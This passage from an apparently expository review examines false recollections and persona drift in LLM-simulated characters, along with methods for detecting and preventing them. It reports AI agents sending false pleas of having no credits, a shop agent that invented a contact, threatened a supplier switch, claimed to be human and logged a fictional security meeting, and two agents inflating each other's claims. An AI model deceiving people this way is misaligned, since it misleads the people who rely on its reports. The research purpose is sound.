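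Drift varies with the model and the subject. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some. Compacting the context, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, did not reliably reset it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in models' internal activations over conversations of up to 15 turns. Models drifted only slightly during coding and writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Both studies concern the default assistant persona, not an assigned character like Ana.

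None of this measures false recollection, but drift in a persona's speech and false recollection can make each other worse. If Ana starts to sound like a cheerful assistant, the software saves what she says in that voice, and her later replies draw on it.

### Agreeing with people and misremembering

Park and colleagues report that Isabella, a character in Smallville, took on other characters' interests over time. This looks like a false memory but mostly isn't one. The others suggested ideas for her Valentine's Day party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely refused, even though the ideas didn't suit her persona. When asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

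The suggestions to Isabella really happened, and her memory store recorded them. Park and colleagues attribute the change to the model's training to follow instructions, which seemed to make the characters too cooperative. The mayoral announcement that Isabella invented came from a different fault, since no one had suggested it to her.

A check against the record would catch the announcement but not the new interest in literature, because after several conversations about Shakespeare the record partly supports that interest. To prevent the new interest, a designer would have to protect the original persona from later entries or make the model more likely to refuse.

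Agreeableness can still produce a false memory. If the neighbour says "You must have been so happy at the wedding" and Ana agrees, her memory now includes a wedding that wasn't there before. Researchers can test whether she is agreeing or inventing by asking her the same question in two copies of the simulation, one with the neighbour's remark and one without. If Ana claims to have been at the wedding only in the copy with the remark, agreement is the likelier cause. If she claims it in both, she is inventing the memory without needing the neighbour's prompt.

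### Caves and treasure in an empty field

The clearest example of inventions spreading through a group comes from *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024), which simulated ten agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents had no personas or initial memories, and all ran on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

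At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation, and moved or stayed put. The summary was its only memory, and the model wrote each new version from the previous one and the latest messages.

The researchers had put no objects in the field, but the agents soon began to describe some:

- At step 4, an agent recommended a nearby cave system for its resources and shelter.
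- At step 10, agent 0 proposed finding "the hidden treasure or secret".
- At step 16, agent 0 reported that the surrounding trees formed a pattern like a map, which might be a clue to the treasure.
- At step 19, agent 2 suggested using a hill as a lookout point.

One invention can support another, as happened with the trees. By step 100, agent 0's memory described the ten agents as an alliance looking for hidden treasure, with agent 0 assigned to investigate the pattern in the trees.

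The inventions appeared where agents were close enough to exchange messages. One cluster talked about the cave and the hill, and another about the treasure and the trees. This suggests that agents picked up the words from one another. It isn't conclusive, because all ten used the same model, which might generate treasure in any story about exploring a mysterious field. A stronger test would be to plant an unlikely object, such as a lighthouse, in one agent's message and see which agents mention it later.

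Takata and colleagues varied how far messages could travel, with ten runs at each distance. When messages travelled further, there were more hallucinations and the messages were more varied. They conclude that hallucinations helped keep the conversation diverse and creative, and that agents who met formed shared narratives and something like social norms.

That is a fair reading for a study of how differences arise between identical agents, but it would be a poor model of people in a field, who could see that there were no trees. The agents' prompts gave them only coordinates, messages and their own summary, so they could not check an invented detail against their surroundings. Smallville's characters at least received observations from the game, so Ana could see that the church was empty on the day of the supposed wedding.

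### Lies, errors and a colleague who never arrived

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a richer simulation for 15 days, with ten agents in each of five parallel worlds. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them. The agents kept a log of events, diaries and notes on their relationships. They also needed credits and energy to survive, and a ledger outside the models recorded every payment.

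In most of the false claims about possessions, an agent said it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent one, when the ledger showed that it had some. The researchers confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude world, 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. The counts are higher than the number of separate incidents, since one plea sent to five agents counts five times.

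Akkil and colleagues classify these claims as deception. In one case, an agent held about 15 credits while repeatedly broadcasting that it was dying. The claims went on too long to be explained by an out-of-date balance in its prompt. The ledger shows that such a claim is false, but not that the model was trying to deceive, since an agent that finds its own earlier plea in memory might repeat it. These numbers therefore don't measure the rate of false recollection.

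Another confirmed case looks more like a memory error. Two seconds after a transfer failed for lack of funds, an agent announced that it had sent the credit. It may have reported the action it attempted without taking in the result.

The mixed world also produced a false belief that several agents shared. The town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent days preparing for the arrival, drawing up a welcome protocol and publishing a welcome letter. In this case the agents had a reason for their belief, because the town's records were wrong, so a log protects a simulation from false memories only if it is accurate.

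Akkil and colleagues label the Gemini world "shared hallucination" because its agents sustained elaborate stories that nothing in the world supported. The label is the researchers' judgement of one representative run, and they didn't trace how the stories passed from agent to agent.

### A shopkeeper with a false past

One strange case happened outside a simulation. In 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its prompt.

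On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody called Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it added that it had gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace to sign the first contract with Andon Labs. That is the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, so it probably came from training.

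The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be a person.

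Agreeableness can't explain the false memory involving Sarah, since Claudius stuck to its story when an employee corrected it. It then invented something bigger instead of retracting the story. The episode ended with another false memory, recorded in its notes, that gave a consistent explanation for the earlier events. A false entry in a memory store can therefore coincide with a return to normal behaviour, so sensible behaviour doesn't show that an agent's memory is accurate.

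Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the setup were misleading. For example, Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was actually using Slack. This is also a single case, involving a model that has since been replaced by newer ones.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, had better tools, and was told to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business improved, and the account mentions no new claim to be human, but two other problems are relevant here.

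Claudius could still pick up a false belief by agreeing with what people told it. During a vote on a name for a new AI manager, one employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence and, after further suggestions, announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

Second, the new manager, which ran on the same model, sometimes exchanged messages with Claudius all night. The two congratulated each other in ever grander terms, ending with "eternal transcendence" and a business spanning four continents, though the shop only ever had branches in San Francisco, New York and London. Neither agent had a reason to doubt the other, and each built on the other's messages. Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer prompts.

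### Three phases of decline

Taillandier and colleagues have proposed a general pattern for how simulated people deteriorate:

1. **Early coherence.** The persona and instructions still control what the agent does, and its behaviour varies only because the model samples its words at random.
2. **Drift.** The history outgrows the prompt, so the agent depends on retrieval and reflections. It retrieves fragments and reinterprets its earlier commitments.
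3. **Collapse.** The agent summarises its own summaries, including statements that nothing supported. Details disappear, and different characters come to resemble the model's default.

They also propose a way to time the decline, starting with a score for how well an agent keeps to its persona:

adherence = (1 − refusals) × (1 − breaks in character) × fit of the remaining replies

If an agent refuses 10% of the time, breaks character 5% of the time and otherwise scores 0.8 for how well it fits its persona, its adherence is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68. The "half-life" is the first time step at which average adherence is half its starting value or less. Taillandier and colleagues expect the half-life to depend on how much uncompressed history fits in the prompt.

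They present all this as hypotheses, and the evidence fits only part of it. The simulated students lost about 8 points between the fourth and eighth turns, then about 2.4 points every four turns. The sharpest decline therefore came at the start, when the personas should still have been coherent according to the proposed phases. A 28-turn conversation is also far too short to exceed a current model's prompt limit. Drift can therefore happen before the prompt is full, though running out of room may make it worse.

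The half-life also seems to depend on the whole set-up, not just the model. Without reminders, the students' scores halved by about turn 20. When the whole persona was repeated, they fell to roughly half only at the end of the conversation, and with specific corrections they stayed well above half. These are symptom scores, not the proposed measure of adherence, but they show how much one design choice can change the result.

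The decline may stop in some settings. Leins and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dongre and colleagues in which models' departure from a set goal levelled off. If adherence levels off above half its starting value, it has no half-life. Leins and colleagues did not see this in their own conversations, and suggest that a partner who keeps making goal-related requests may help a model keep to its goal.

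The third phase has the least direct support. The all-night conversations in Anthropic's shop resemble a collapse, since two agents with different roles ended up writing in the same style. By contrast, Takata and colleagues found that their agents' memories remained distinct after 100 rounds of summarising their own summaries. The agents' answers to a personality test also spread from two types to five, although the agents had started without personas to lose.

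Other results suggest that false memories can die out. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, agents improved over time when only checked cases entered memory. When Jiang and colleagues planted wrong values in an assistant's memory, the damage was much smaller if another entry still contained the correct value. Ana's false memory of the wedding might likewise fade if Marco's sister lived in the town and could say she was single.

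The proposed half-life would not detect the wedding, because Ana answers, stays in character, and chats about a friend's family, which fits her persona as a baker. Her adherence could remain perfect while false entries accumulated in her memory store, so researchers who want to know whether false recollections build up need to count those entries separately.

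## Can a false recollection be detected?

Counting the false entries in Ana's memory store requires a way to recognise them. Researchers have developed dozens of methods for detecting hallucinations, mostly for factual questions whose answers can be looked up. For Ana, the methods differ mainly in what they compare her reply with: the model's other replies, a set of documents, her own memory store, or a log of what happened in the town.

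### How surveys classify the methods

Two early surveys supplied categories that later ones still use. Ji and colleagues separated intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, and in 2023 Lei Huang and colleagues separated errors of factuality from errors of faithfulness. Alansari and Luqman note that the kind of error affects which detector works. Signals such as the model's attention to a supplied text often help detect departures from that text, whereas detecting errors about the world needs outside evidence. Ana's invented lunch departs from her record, so a detector needs that record more than general facts about the world.

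Alansari and Luqman sort the methods into five families:

- **Uncertainty-based** methods treat low confidence as a warning sign.
- **Self-consistency** methods have the model answer several times and look for disagreement.
- **Retrieval-based** methods compare the reply with documents.
- **Embedding-based** methods measure how close the embeddings of the reply and its source are.
- **Learning-based** methods train a classifier, usually on labelled examples of true and false output.

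An embedding-based method could easily miss Ana's claim that Marco started at the mill, because her memory store contains "Marco is looking for work", which conflicts with the claim but is close to it in subject. A classifier would need many labelled false recollections, and might still fail on kinds that were not in its training data. Some classifiers use the model's internal activations, but the studies described earlier did not test such classifiers on a character's memories.

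Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, group detection methods by how much of the model they can access. White-box methods use the model's activations or probabilities, and black-box methods use only its text. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, group methods by whether the errors come from data, training or generation. They conclude that most methods check the output and few trace the cause of an error.

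Little of this work addresses memory. The survey of agents that described four faults in memory systems found relatively many ways to detect errors of perception, but few for errors in memory or in communication between agents. It explains that perception happens near the surface of an agent, where mistakes are easy to locate, while the effects of memory and communication are mixed with those of many intermediate steps by the time they reach the final output. This makes a memory error hard to detect from Ana's reply alone, but less so for the designers of her town, who can record every step.

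### Measuring how much the answers vary

The simplest detector uses the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. It averages their negative logarithms and flags a reply when the average is high. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is about 0.65. If the last probability were 0.9, the average would be about 0.14.

A low probability may only reflect a choice of words, however. "Over lunch he told me about the wedding" and "He told me about the wedding over lunch" compete for probability although they make the same claim. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by measuring disagreement in meaning:

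1. The model answers the same question several times, ten in their main experiments.
2. Another model, or a tool built for the purpose, checks each pair of answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The detector calculates the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in a group.

Suppose that the neighbour's question about Marco produces five replies about his sister's wedding, three about a job at the mill and two about old times in Lisbon. The entropy is

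−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If all ten replies mean that he is looking for work, the entropy is 0, even if the wording differs. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by AUC, which here is the chance that the method rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. It averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

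Long replies need an extra step because two honest accounts of the same day can mention different things. If Ana and Marco discussed both the bread and the weather, the detector could otherwise flag her for mentioning the bread in one reply and the weather in another. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers to those questions. For Ana, one such question might be "What did you and Marco do after you met at the market?"

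### False memories that stay the same

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how serious this limit is. It counts an error as repeated if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's top answer. The table gives the range of AUC over four open-weight models and two sets of factual questions.

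| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes of that model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy failed almost by definition, since answers that all agree have an entropy near zero. The other methods also got worse, which is more informative. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of the mistakes.

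A model may repeat the same false recollection across samples for two reasons. It may have a strong stereotype, such as the grandmother who teaches baking, and produce it nearly every time. Or the software may have saved an earlier invention. On Thursday, before the lunch is in Ana's store, ten replies might describe ten different conversations with Marco, and semantic entropy would be high. By Saturday the lunch is in her prompt, all ten replies mention it, and the entropy is 0. A designer who relies on sampling has to run the check before the software saves the reply.

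Some systems designed to save money would make this blind spot worse. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes a two-stage detector that consults a second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent with each other. Ana's answers on Saturday agree completely, so the detector would accept her recollection of the lunch without consulting the second model.

The second model helped Tan and colleagues because different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. If Ana's lunch is not in the prompt, a second model will probably invent something else or decline to answer, and the disagreement will expose the invention. But both models will report the lunch if the prompt contains it, so comparing them will not help.

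Li and colleagues cite evidence that models overestimate the accuracy of their answers when they state their confidence in words, so asking Ana how sure she is would take less work but may not reveal a false recollection.

### Checking claims against documents or memories

Retrieval-based detectors look for evidence outside the model. JointCQ, one of the systems that Alansari and Luqman review, extracts the claims from an answer, writes a search query for each, and has a verifier label each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. It was right 80.58% of the time on HalluQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese.

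A web search would find no evidence about Ana. It would return nothing about the wedding of Marco's sister, or worse, a page about a real Marco. Her true statement that he is looking for work would be as unverifiable as her false ones.

A detector could instead search Ana's memory store and test whether the entries entail each claim, meaning the claim must be true if the entries are. Researchers call this natural language inference, and it has three possible results. The entry "Marco is looking for work" entails Ana's statement that he needs a job, contradicts her claim that he started at the mill on Monday, and is neutral on her claim about lunch. A detector that flags only contradictions will accept the lunch claim. If it also flags everything neutral, it will flag "he looked so tired, poor man" and perhaps "lovely morning" as well as the lunch claim.

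Lamba and colleagues list persona characteristics among the things a detector can compare a reply with, but caution that these checks may work less well in loosely structured or very open-ended conversation. One possible reason is that much of what a baker says to a neighbour is opinion, politeness or small talk that would not follow from any record.

A store can also be incomplete or wrong. If the search misses the entry about Marco's job hunt, the detector will flag a true recollection as unsupported. If the store contains a false entry, the detector will approve a false recollection based on it. A more accurate entailment test would approve such recollections more reliably.

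### A second model as judge

Another language model can judge whether Ana's reply is hallucinated. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models as judges. They inserted errors into true passages and into records of real agents at work, so they knew where each error was. A judge could answer "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "uncertain", and an uncertain verdict earned half a point. The test set was balanced, and a judge that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%.

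Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on passages with altered facts, at about 84%, and most other models scored between 50% and 70%. On the agents' records, the best score was 72.36% in English and 64.55% in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues explain that a judge can often recognise an altered fact from its training, but has to compare many parts of a long record to find an agent's error. Judging Ana requires the same kind of comparison.

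The agents' errors included misreporting what a tool had returned, which resembles Ana misreporting a memory the software retrieved. The test did not cover errors in a memory store, and stronger models have appeared since. Extra reasoning, web search and further training each helped the judges somewhat but did not solve the problem.

Qiu and colleagues also wrote encyclopedia-style entries about things that do not exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often answered "uncertain" to the English entries, while some smaller models were more likely to call them hallucinated. Ana and Marco do not exist either, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge should answer "uncertain" to everything Ana says, including statements that are true in her town.

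Even a fairly accurate judge would raise many false alarms if false recollections were rare. Suppose that 5 of Ana's 100 claims are false and a judge correctly classifies 84% of the true claims and 84% of the false ones. It would catch about 4 of the false claims but also flag about 15 of the 95 true ones, so only about 22% of its alarms would be correct.

Combining weak detectors helps only if they fail in different cases. Alansari and Luqman point out that uncertainty and self-consistency methods both miss confident errors, so using them together may add little. A judge with Ana's record would complement either method.

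### Tests made for characters

Since a true statement can still be wrong for a character to make, tests made for characters label what each one could know.

In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) placed 14 characters from four series of novels at particular moments in their stories and wrote 10,895 interview questions for them. Some questions were about later events, such as asking Harry Potter in his first year at school who his wife is. Others asked whether the character had witnessed a past event, or about the past in general. Some questions had false premises, such as how Harry joined Slytherin, which is not his school house.

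On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o answered 90% correctly when the character had been present at the event, 74% when the character had been absent and 46% when the event lay in the future. It answered 65.5% correctly for questions about the past in general, including those with false premises. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the pattern makes sense, since a model trained on the whole series can recall a scene more easily but has more trouble ignoring the ending.

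GPT-4 Turbo graded these answers. To check the grading, Ahn and colleagues marked 300 replies by hand and found that judges agreed with their marks much more often when given a label stating what the character knew at that moment. Judges scoring personality instead can favour less accurate characters. With plain retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo's characters got their highest personality score, 6.55 on a scale from 1 to 7, but answered only 33.5% of the questions about the future correctly. When the model first worked out whether the event had happened yet and whether the character was there, accuracy on the future rose to 92.5% and the personality score fell to 6.27. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the judge favoured characters who disclosed freely. A judge scoring Ana for liveliness might similarly prefer an account of the wedding to "I don't remember".

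*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents RoleFact, which includes a detector that works during the conversation. It splits a character's reply into individual claims and checks each against scenes retrieved from the script. If the scenes don't support a claim, the model judges several times whether the story does. If fewer than 60% of those judgements are positive, the system removes the claim from the reply.

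The researchers tested this on 72,000 interviews with more than 2,000 characters. Many questions were traps, such as asking Anakin from *Star Wars* about a friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*. The share of supported facts in GPT-3.5's replies to these questions rose from 61% to 72%. In interviews about particular scenes, the number of facts the character could not yet know fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies.

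This success depended partly on the model having been trained on the stories. When Sadeq and colleagues replaced the names in the prompts, the share of supported facts fell from 72% to 56%. No model has been trained on Ana's story, so the repeated judgements could only measure whether a lunch with Marco sounds plausible. Because it does, a designer would have to drop that step and rely on the record alone.

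Knowing a story doesn't guarantee that a model will catch errors about its characters, either. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could spot errors about things a character knows and things it doesn't. The latest models of the time struggled with both, especially when the knowledge was familiar.

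Two benchmarks from 2026 use multiple-choice questions, so they don't need a judge. In *CHARM*, GPT-5.5 recognised the limit of a character's knowledge in 86.9% of cases and respected it in 45.2%. Han and colleagues also checked whether its out-of-character answers were lucky guesses. They took 519 cases in which the model had recognised the limit but still picked the factually correct answer about an outside person. When the model then played that person, it answered a question about the same person correctly in 510 of those cases. The model had learned these facts and failed to withhold them, so fact-checking its answers would have found no errors.

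Tang and colleagues built their labels from four ways a character can come to know a fact: taking part in an event, observing it, belonging to a group that shares the information, and living in a world where everyone knows it. Without such labels, the more elaborate retrieval systems RAPTOR and HippoRAG did about as badly as plain retrieval, declining only 8.7% and 11.3% of the questions they should have.

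These multiple-choice tests measure how often characters fail when the researcher already knows the right option. They do not show that software could find the same failures in free conversation. They also test only what a character could know, and a character who was present at a scene can still invent what somebody said there.

### Comparing what Ana says with a log

The software that runs Ana's town can log where people were, what they did and what they said in a file that no model can edit. A detector would extract the claims from Ana's reply, find the log entries for the relevant people and times, and label each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the log. A database query can check some claims, such as whether Ana was at the market on Tuesday, without a language model.

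This is the most direct test because it compares the claim with what happened in the town. The detector does not need to infer the truth from the model's confidence, and saving the lunch to Ana's store does not change the log. A test of final answers alone, as *HaluMem* points out, reveals memory errors only indirectly. Comparing Ana's reply with the prompt and the store as well as the log can show where an error began:

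| What went wrong | Does the prompt support the reply? | Does the store? | Does the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented a lunch while composing the reply | No | No | No |
| The search returned last year's entry about the sawmill and missed the newer one | Yes | No | No |
| A bad merge left "Marco started at the mill" in the store | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model guessed correctly about something Ana's store omits | No | No | Yes |

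The last row is a case of factual overreach, which can't be detected from a log that records only what happened. The log also has to record who perceived each event, much as Tang and colleagues' labels do.

The log also does not cover Ana's life before the simulation began, so it cannot be used to check whether her grandmother taught her to bake. It does not cover inner states either. If the software does not simulate tiredness, no entry can confirm or refute that Marco looked tired. A missing entry is evidence against a claim only if the log records every event of that kind.

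The log also has to record what the software did, not what it announced. Otherwise, the log could contain a mistake like the one the Emergence World town hall made about Lux.

Matching speech to a log can still produce errors. "We had such a good talk after the market" implies a conversation without saying when or where, and the model that extracts the claims may miss the implication or add one. A mismatch also doesn't show why Ana said something false. If her persona gives her a reason to hide where Marco works, she may be lying in character when she tells the neighbour that he has a job at the mill. To distinguish a lie from a false recollection, a researcher would also have to examine her memory store and the plan that led to the reply.

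## What prevents false recollections?

Detecting Ana's invented lunch doesn't stop her from inventing another. To prevent false recollections, a designer can train the model differently, change how it writes or what it retrieves, check a reply before saving it, or let ordinary software decide what happens in the town. Training has made characters much more consistent with their personas, and software outside the model can stop them from spending money they don't have. It is harder to stop them from inventing a plausible conversation that the record doesn't rule out.

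### What the surveys report

Lamba and colleagues distinguish mitigation, which corrects false output, from prevention, which improves the data, the training or the limits on what a model writes. They conclude that mitigation mostly leaves the causes of errors in place. The benefits vary widely, and many of the figures come from older models. Supplying retrieved documents raised the share of exactly right answers on one set of factual questions by 10 percentage points. Having a model review its own medical answers cut inconsistency only from 8.69% to 7.38%.

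*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* sorts methods for reducing hallucination in agents into ten approaches and records which kinds of error researchers had tried each one on. These kinds include errors in retrieving memories and in updating them.

| Approach | How it works | Retrieval | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| External knowledge | Gives the agent rules, past cases or a model of its world | Yes | Yes |
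| Internal knowledge | Draws out what the model knows, or edits it | No | Yes |
| Contrastive learning | Trains the model to tell similar examples apart | No | Yes |
| Curriculum learning | Trains on easy tasks before hard ones | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards good results | No | No |
| Causal learning | Models causes instead of mere correlations | No | No |
| Graph learning | Arranges memories, tools or agents as a network | Yes | Yes |
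| Decoding optimisation | Adjusts token probabilities as the model writes | No | No |
| Self-verification | Has the agent review its own output | No | No |
| Outside validators | Has a separate system check the output | Yes | Yes |

Researchers had tried all ten approaches on planning errors, but only three on retrieval and five on updating. The table doesn't show which approaches worked. The lack of self-verification may matter less than it seems, because an agent that checks a false memory only against its own stored memories may find nothing wrong with it.

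Since the survey came out in 2025, researchers have started working on some of these areas. *From Facts to Insights* trains a small model to write memories from a persona's point of view. Another team used human preferences to train the importance ratings that help decide which memories a character retrieves.

### Training a character to stay within its past

*Character-LLM* (2023) introduced an early method for preventing false recollections. It trained models on scenes from a character's life and added scenes in which the character was confused by questions about things they could not know. The models learned to imitate that confusion.

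If false recollections come from training, the direct remedy is to reward "I don't remember" when the record lacks the answer. Researchers have already used rewards for abstention to control the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination on factual questions. For a character, the reward has to depend on the prompt, because "I don't remember" is right only when the prompt lacks Marco's conversation. A developer could write each training question in two versions, one with the relevant memory and one without, and reward recall in the first and abstention in the second. If "I don't remember" earned a reward in both, the model would learn to say it even when the prompt contains the memory.

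Researchers have put more work into rewarding consistency. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a student, a patient seeking mental health support, or a partner in casual conversation. Without this training, simulated patients tended to recover from depression within a few turns.

The model talked to a second model, which played the teacher, therapist or other partner. A judge, also a language model, gave each of the character's lines 1 if it fitted the persona and 0 if it didn't. The score for a conversation is

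consistency = (number of lines that fit the persona) / (number of lines)

Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce lines that earned a reward. The model received the whole conversation so far at every turn, so it could learn to stay in character late in a conversation as well as at the start.

Consistency rose in relative terms by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. The untrained model had scored about 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82 in earlier measurements. If it started from the same scores here, the trained versions reached roughly 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99. Reinforcement learning also beat ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

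A model judge supplied both the reward and the main test score, which could inflate the result, though human ratings of ten conversations were in the same direction. The test conversations were new but used existing personas.

This reward would discourage Ana from mentioning the bakery in Lisbon, which her persona rules out. It would not discourage her from mentioning lunch with Marco, because that is consistent with being a baker who has never left town. Abdulhai and colleagues also defined a score that compares each line with all the character's earlier lines, but did not train on it. That score would flag a contradiction if Ana credited her grandmother first and a cookery school later. It would not flag the lunch when she first mentioned it, and would penalize her if she later retracted it.

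Fine-tuning can also help a persona keep its voice for longer, though the persona may still report things that never happened. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic deliberations and measured how accurately a classifier could identify the speaker. From early to late turns, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for personas created by prompting alone and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. On one set of proceedings, the classifier's accuracy fell by 0.448 for a prompted GPT model and rose by 0.127 for its fine-tuned counterpart.

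### Choosing better steps in a simulated town

*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the training closest to Ana's situation. It used an architecture like Smallville's and collected human judgements on the steps that lead to a character's behaviour.

Eight software engineers controlled two or three characters at a time in 30 social events. Whenever one of these characters had to plan, act, speak, rate a memory's importance or form a reflection, GPT-4o wrote three options, and the engineer chose the best or wrote a better one. The engineers had to consider whether an option was feasible and consistent with what the character had observed and remembered. Over four weeks, they produced 57,239 pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

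The researchers then trained three small open-weight models, first to imitate the preferred outputs and then to favour them over the rejected ones. They tested the models on ten new events with different characters. Two language models scored each character's behaviour from 1 to 5, including how well it fitted the event's constraints, the available information and the character's profile:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After both stages |
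|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.79 | 2.93 | 2.89 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.12 | 2.55 | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.29 | 2.93 | 2.91 |

GPT-5.2 scored 3.09 without this training, and people controlling the characters scored 3.41. Most of the gain came from imitating good steps.

Characters run by the 14-billion-parameter model also spent less time on misleading interactions, down from 8% to 2%. Before training, Isabella invited nobody to her coffee tasting, another character spread the wrong details, and no one came. After training, she told people about it, they passed the news on, and most of them attended. This is only one example, but it shows how a better decision by one character can keep a false story from being the only one that people hear.

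The study also tested better ranking of memories, a remedy that memory builders favour. GPT-4o's preferred importance rating matched the engineers' choice only 29.3% of the time, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. But when Gao and colleagues replaced only the component that rates importance, the effects were small and mixed. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 2.12 to 2.24, while the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 1.79 to 1.73. Importance is only one part of retrieval, so this result doesn't refute the builders' view, but it suggests that a model needs help using memories as well as finding them.

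Both training projects suggest that much of a character's behaviour follows from what developers reward or demonstrate. They don't show whether the models lacked a check on their own memories or had one and learned to use it. Neither project compared what characters said about their past with a full log. Gao and colleagues also had only one person label each step, so they could not measure how often labellers would disagree.

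### Changing how the model writes

Prompting is the easiest thing to try, but it has limits. Earlier tests showed that it helps to have the model first work out whether an event has happened yet and whether its character was there, and that persona drift slows when reminders name the behaviour to correct. Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their models to stay in role and regenerated replies in which a model forgot its role, but they still found inconsistencies, which led them to use reinforcement learning.

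Decoding methods leave the prompt alone and change how the system picks each token. One kind runs the model both with and without the supplied record, then favours tokens that the record makes more likely:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the record − a × score without it

Here *a* sets how strongly to favour the record. Yuriko from Smallville, for example, confused her neighbour Adam Smith with the economist. Suppose her record says he is a gardener. With the record in the prompt, "economist" scores 4 and "gardener" 3. Without it, "economist" scores 5 and "gardener" 0. If *a* is 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 for "economist" and 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 for "gardener", so "gardener" now scores higher.

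Lamba and colleagues list a decoding method that produced up to 2.9 times as many exactly right answers in tests that included texts contradicting what the model had learned. The improvement needed no new training, which modestly supports the view that models have usable information but give it too little weight.

However, the formula doesn't help when the record has a gap. If nothing in the record bears on a wedding, the word "wedding" scores about the same with the record as without it. If both scores are *s*, the formula gives (1 + a)s − as = s, so the score doesn't change. If the record contains a false entry, the method makes Ana more likely to repeat it.

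Another option is to sample several answers and keep the most common one. Lamba and colleagues report a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems, which have one right answer that different lines of reasoning can reach. But if Ana's record doesn't include how she learned to bake, the most common answer may just be the most conventional one.

### Better retrieval, and a check before saving

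Retrieval has one clear success with personas. Tang and colleagues labeled each fact with the characters who could know it, which made their system far better at declining questions a character shouldn't be able to answer, without reducing its correct answers to other questions. This supports the builders' view, at least for errors about who knows what. The builders' broader claim has less support, because much cleaner memory stores left the rate of false answers about the same.

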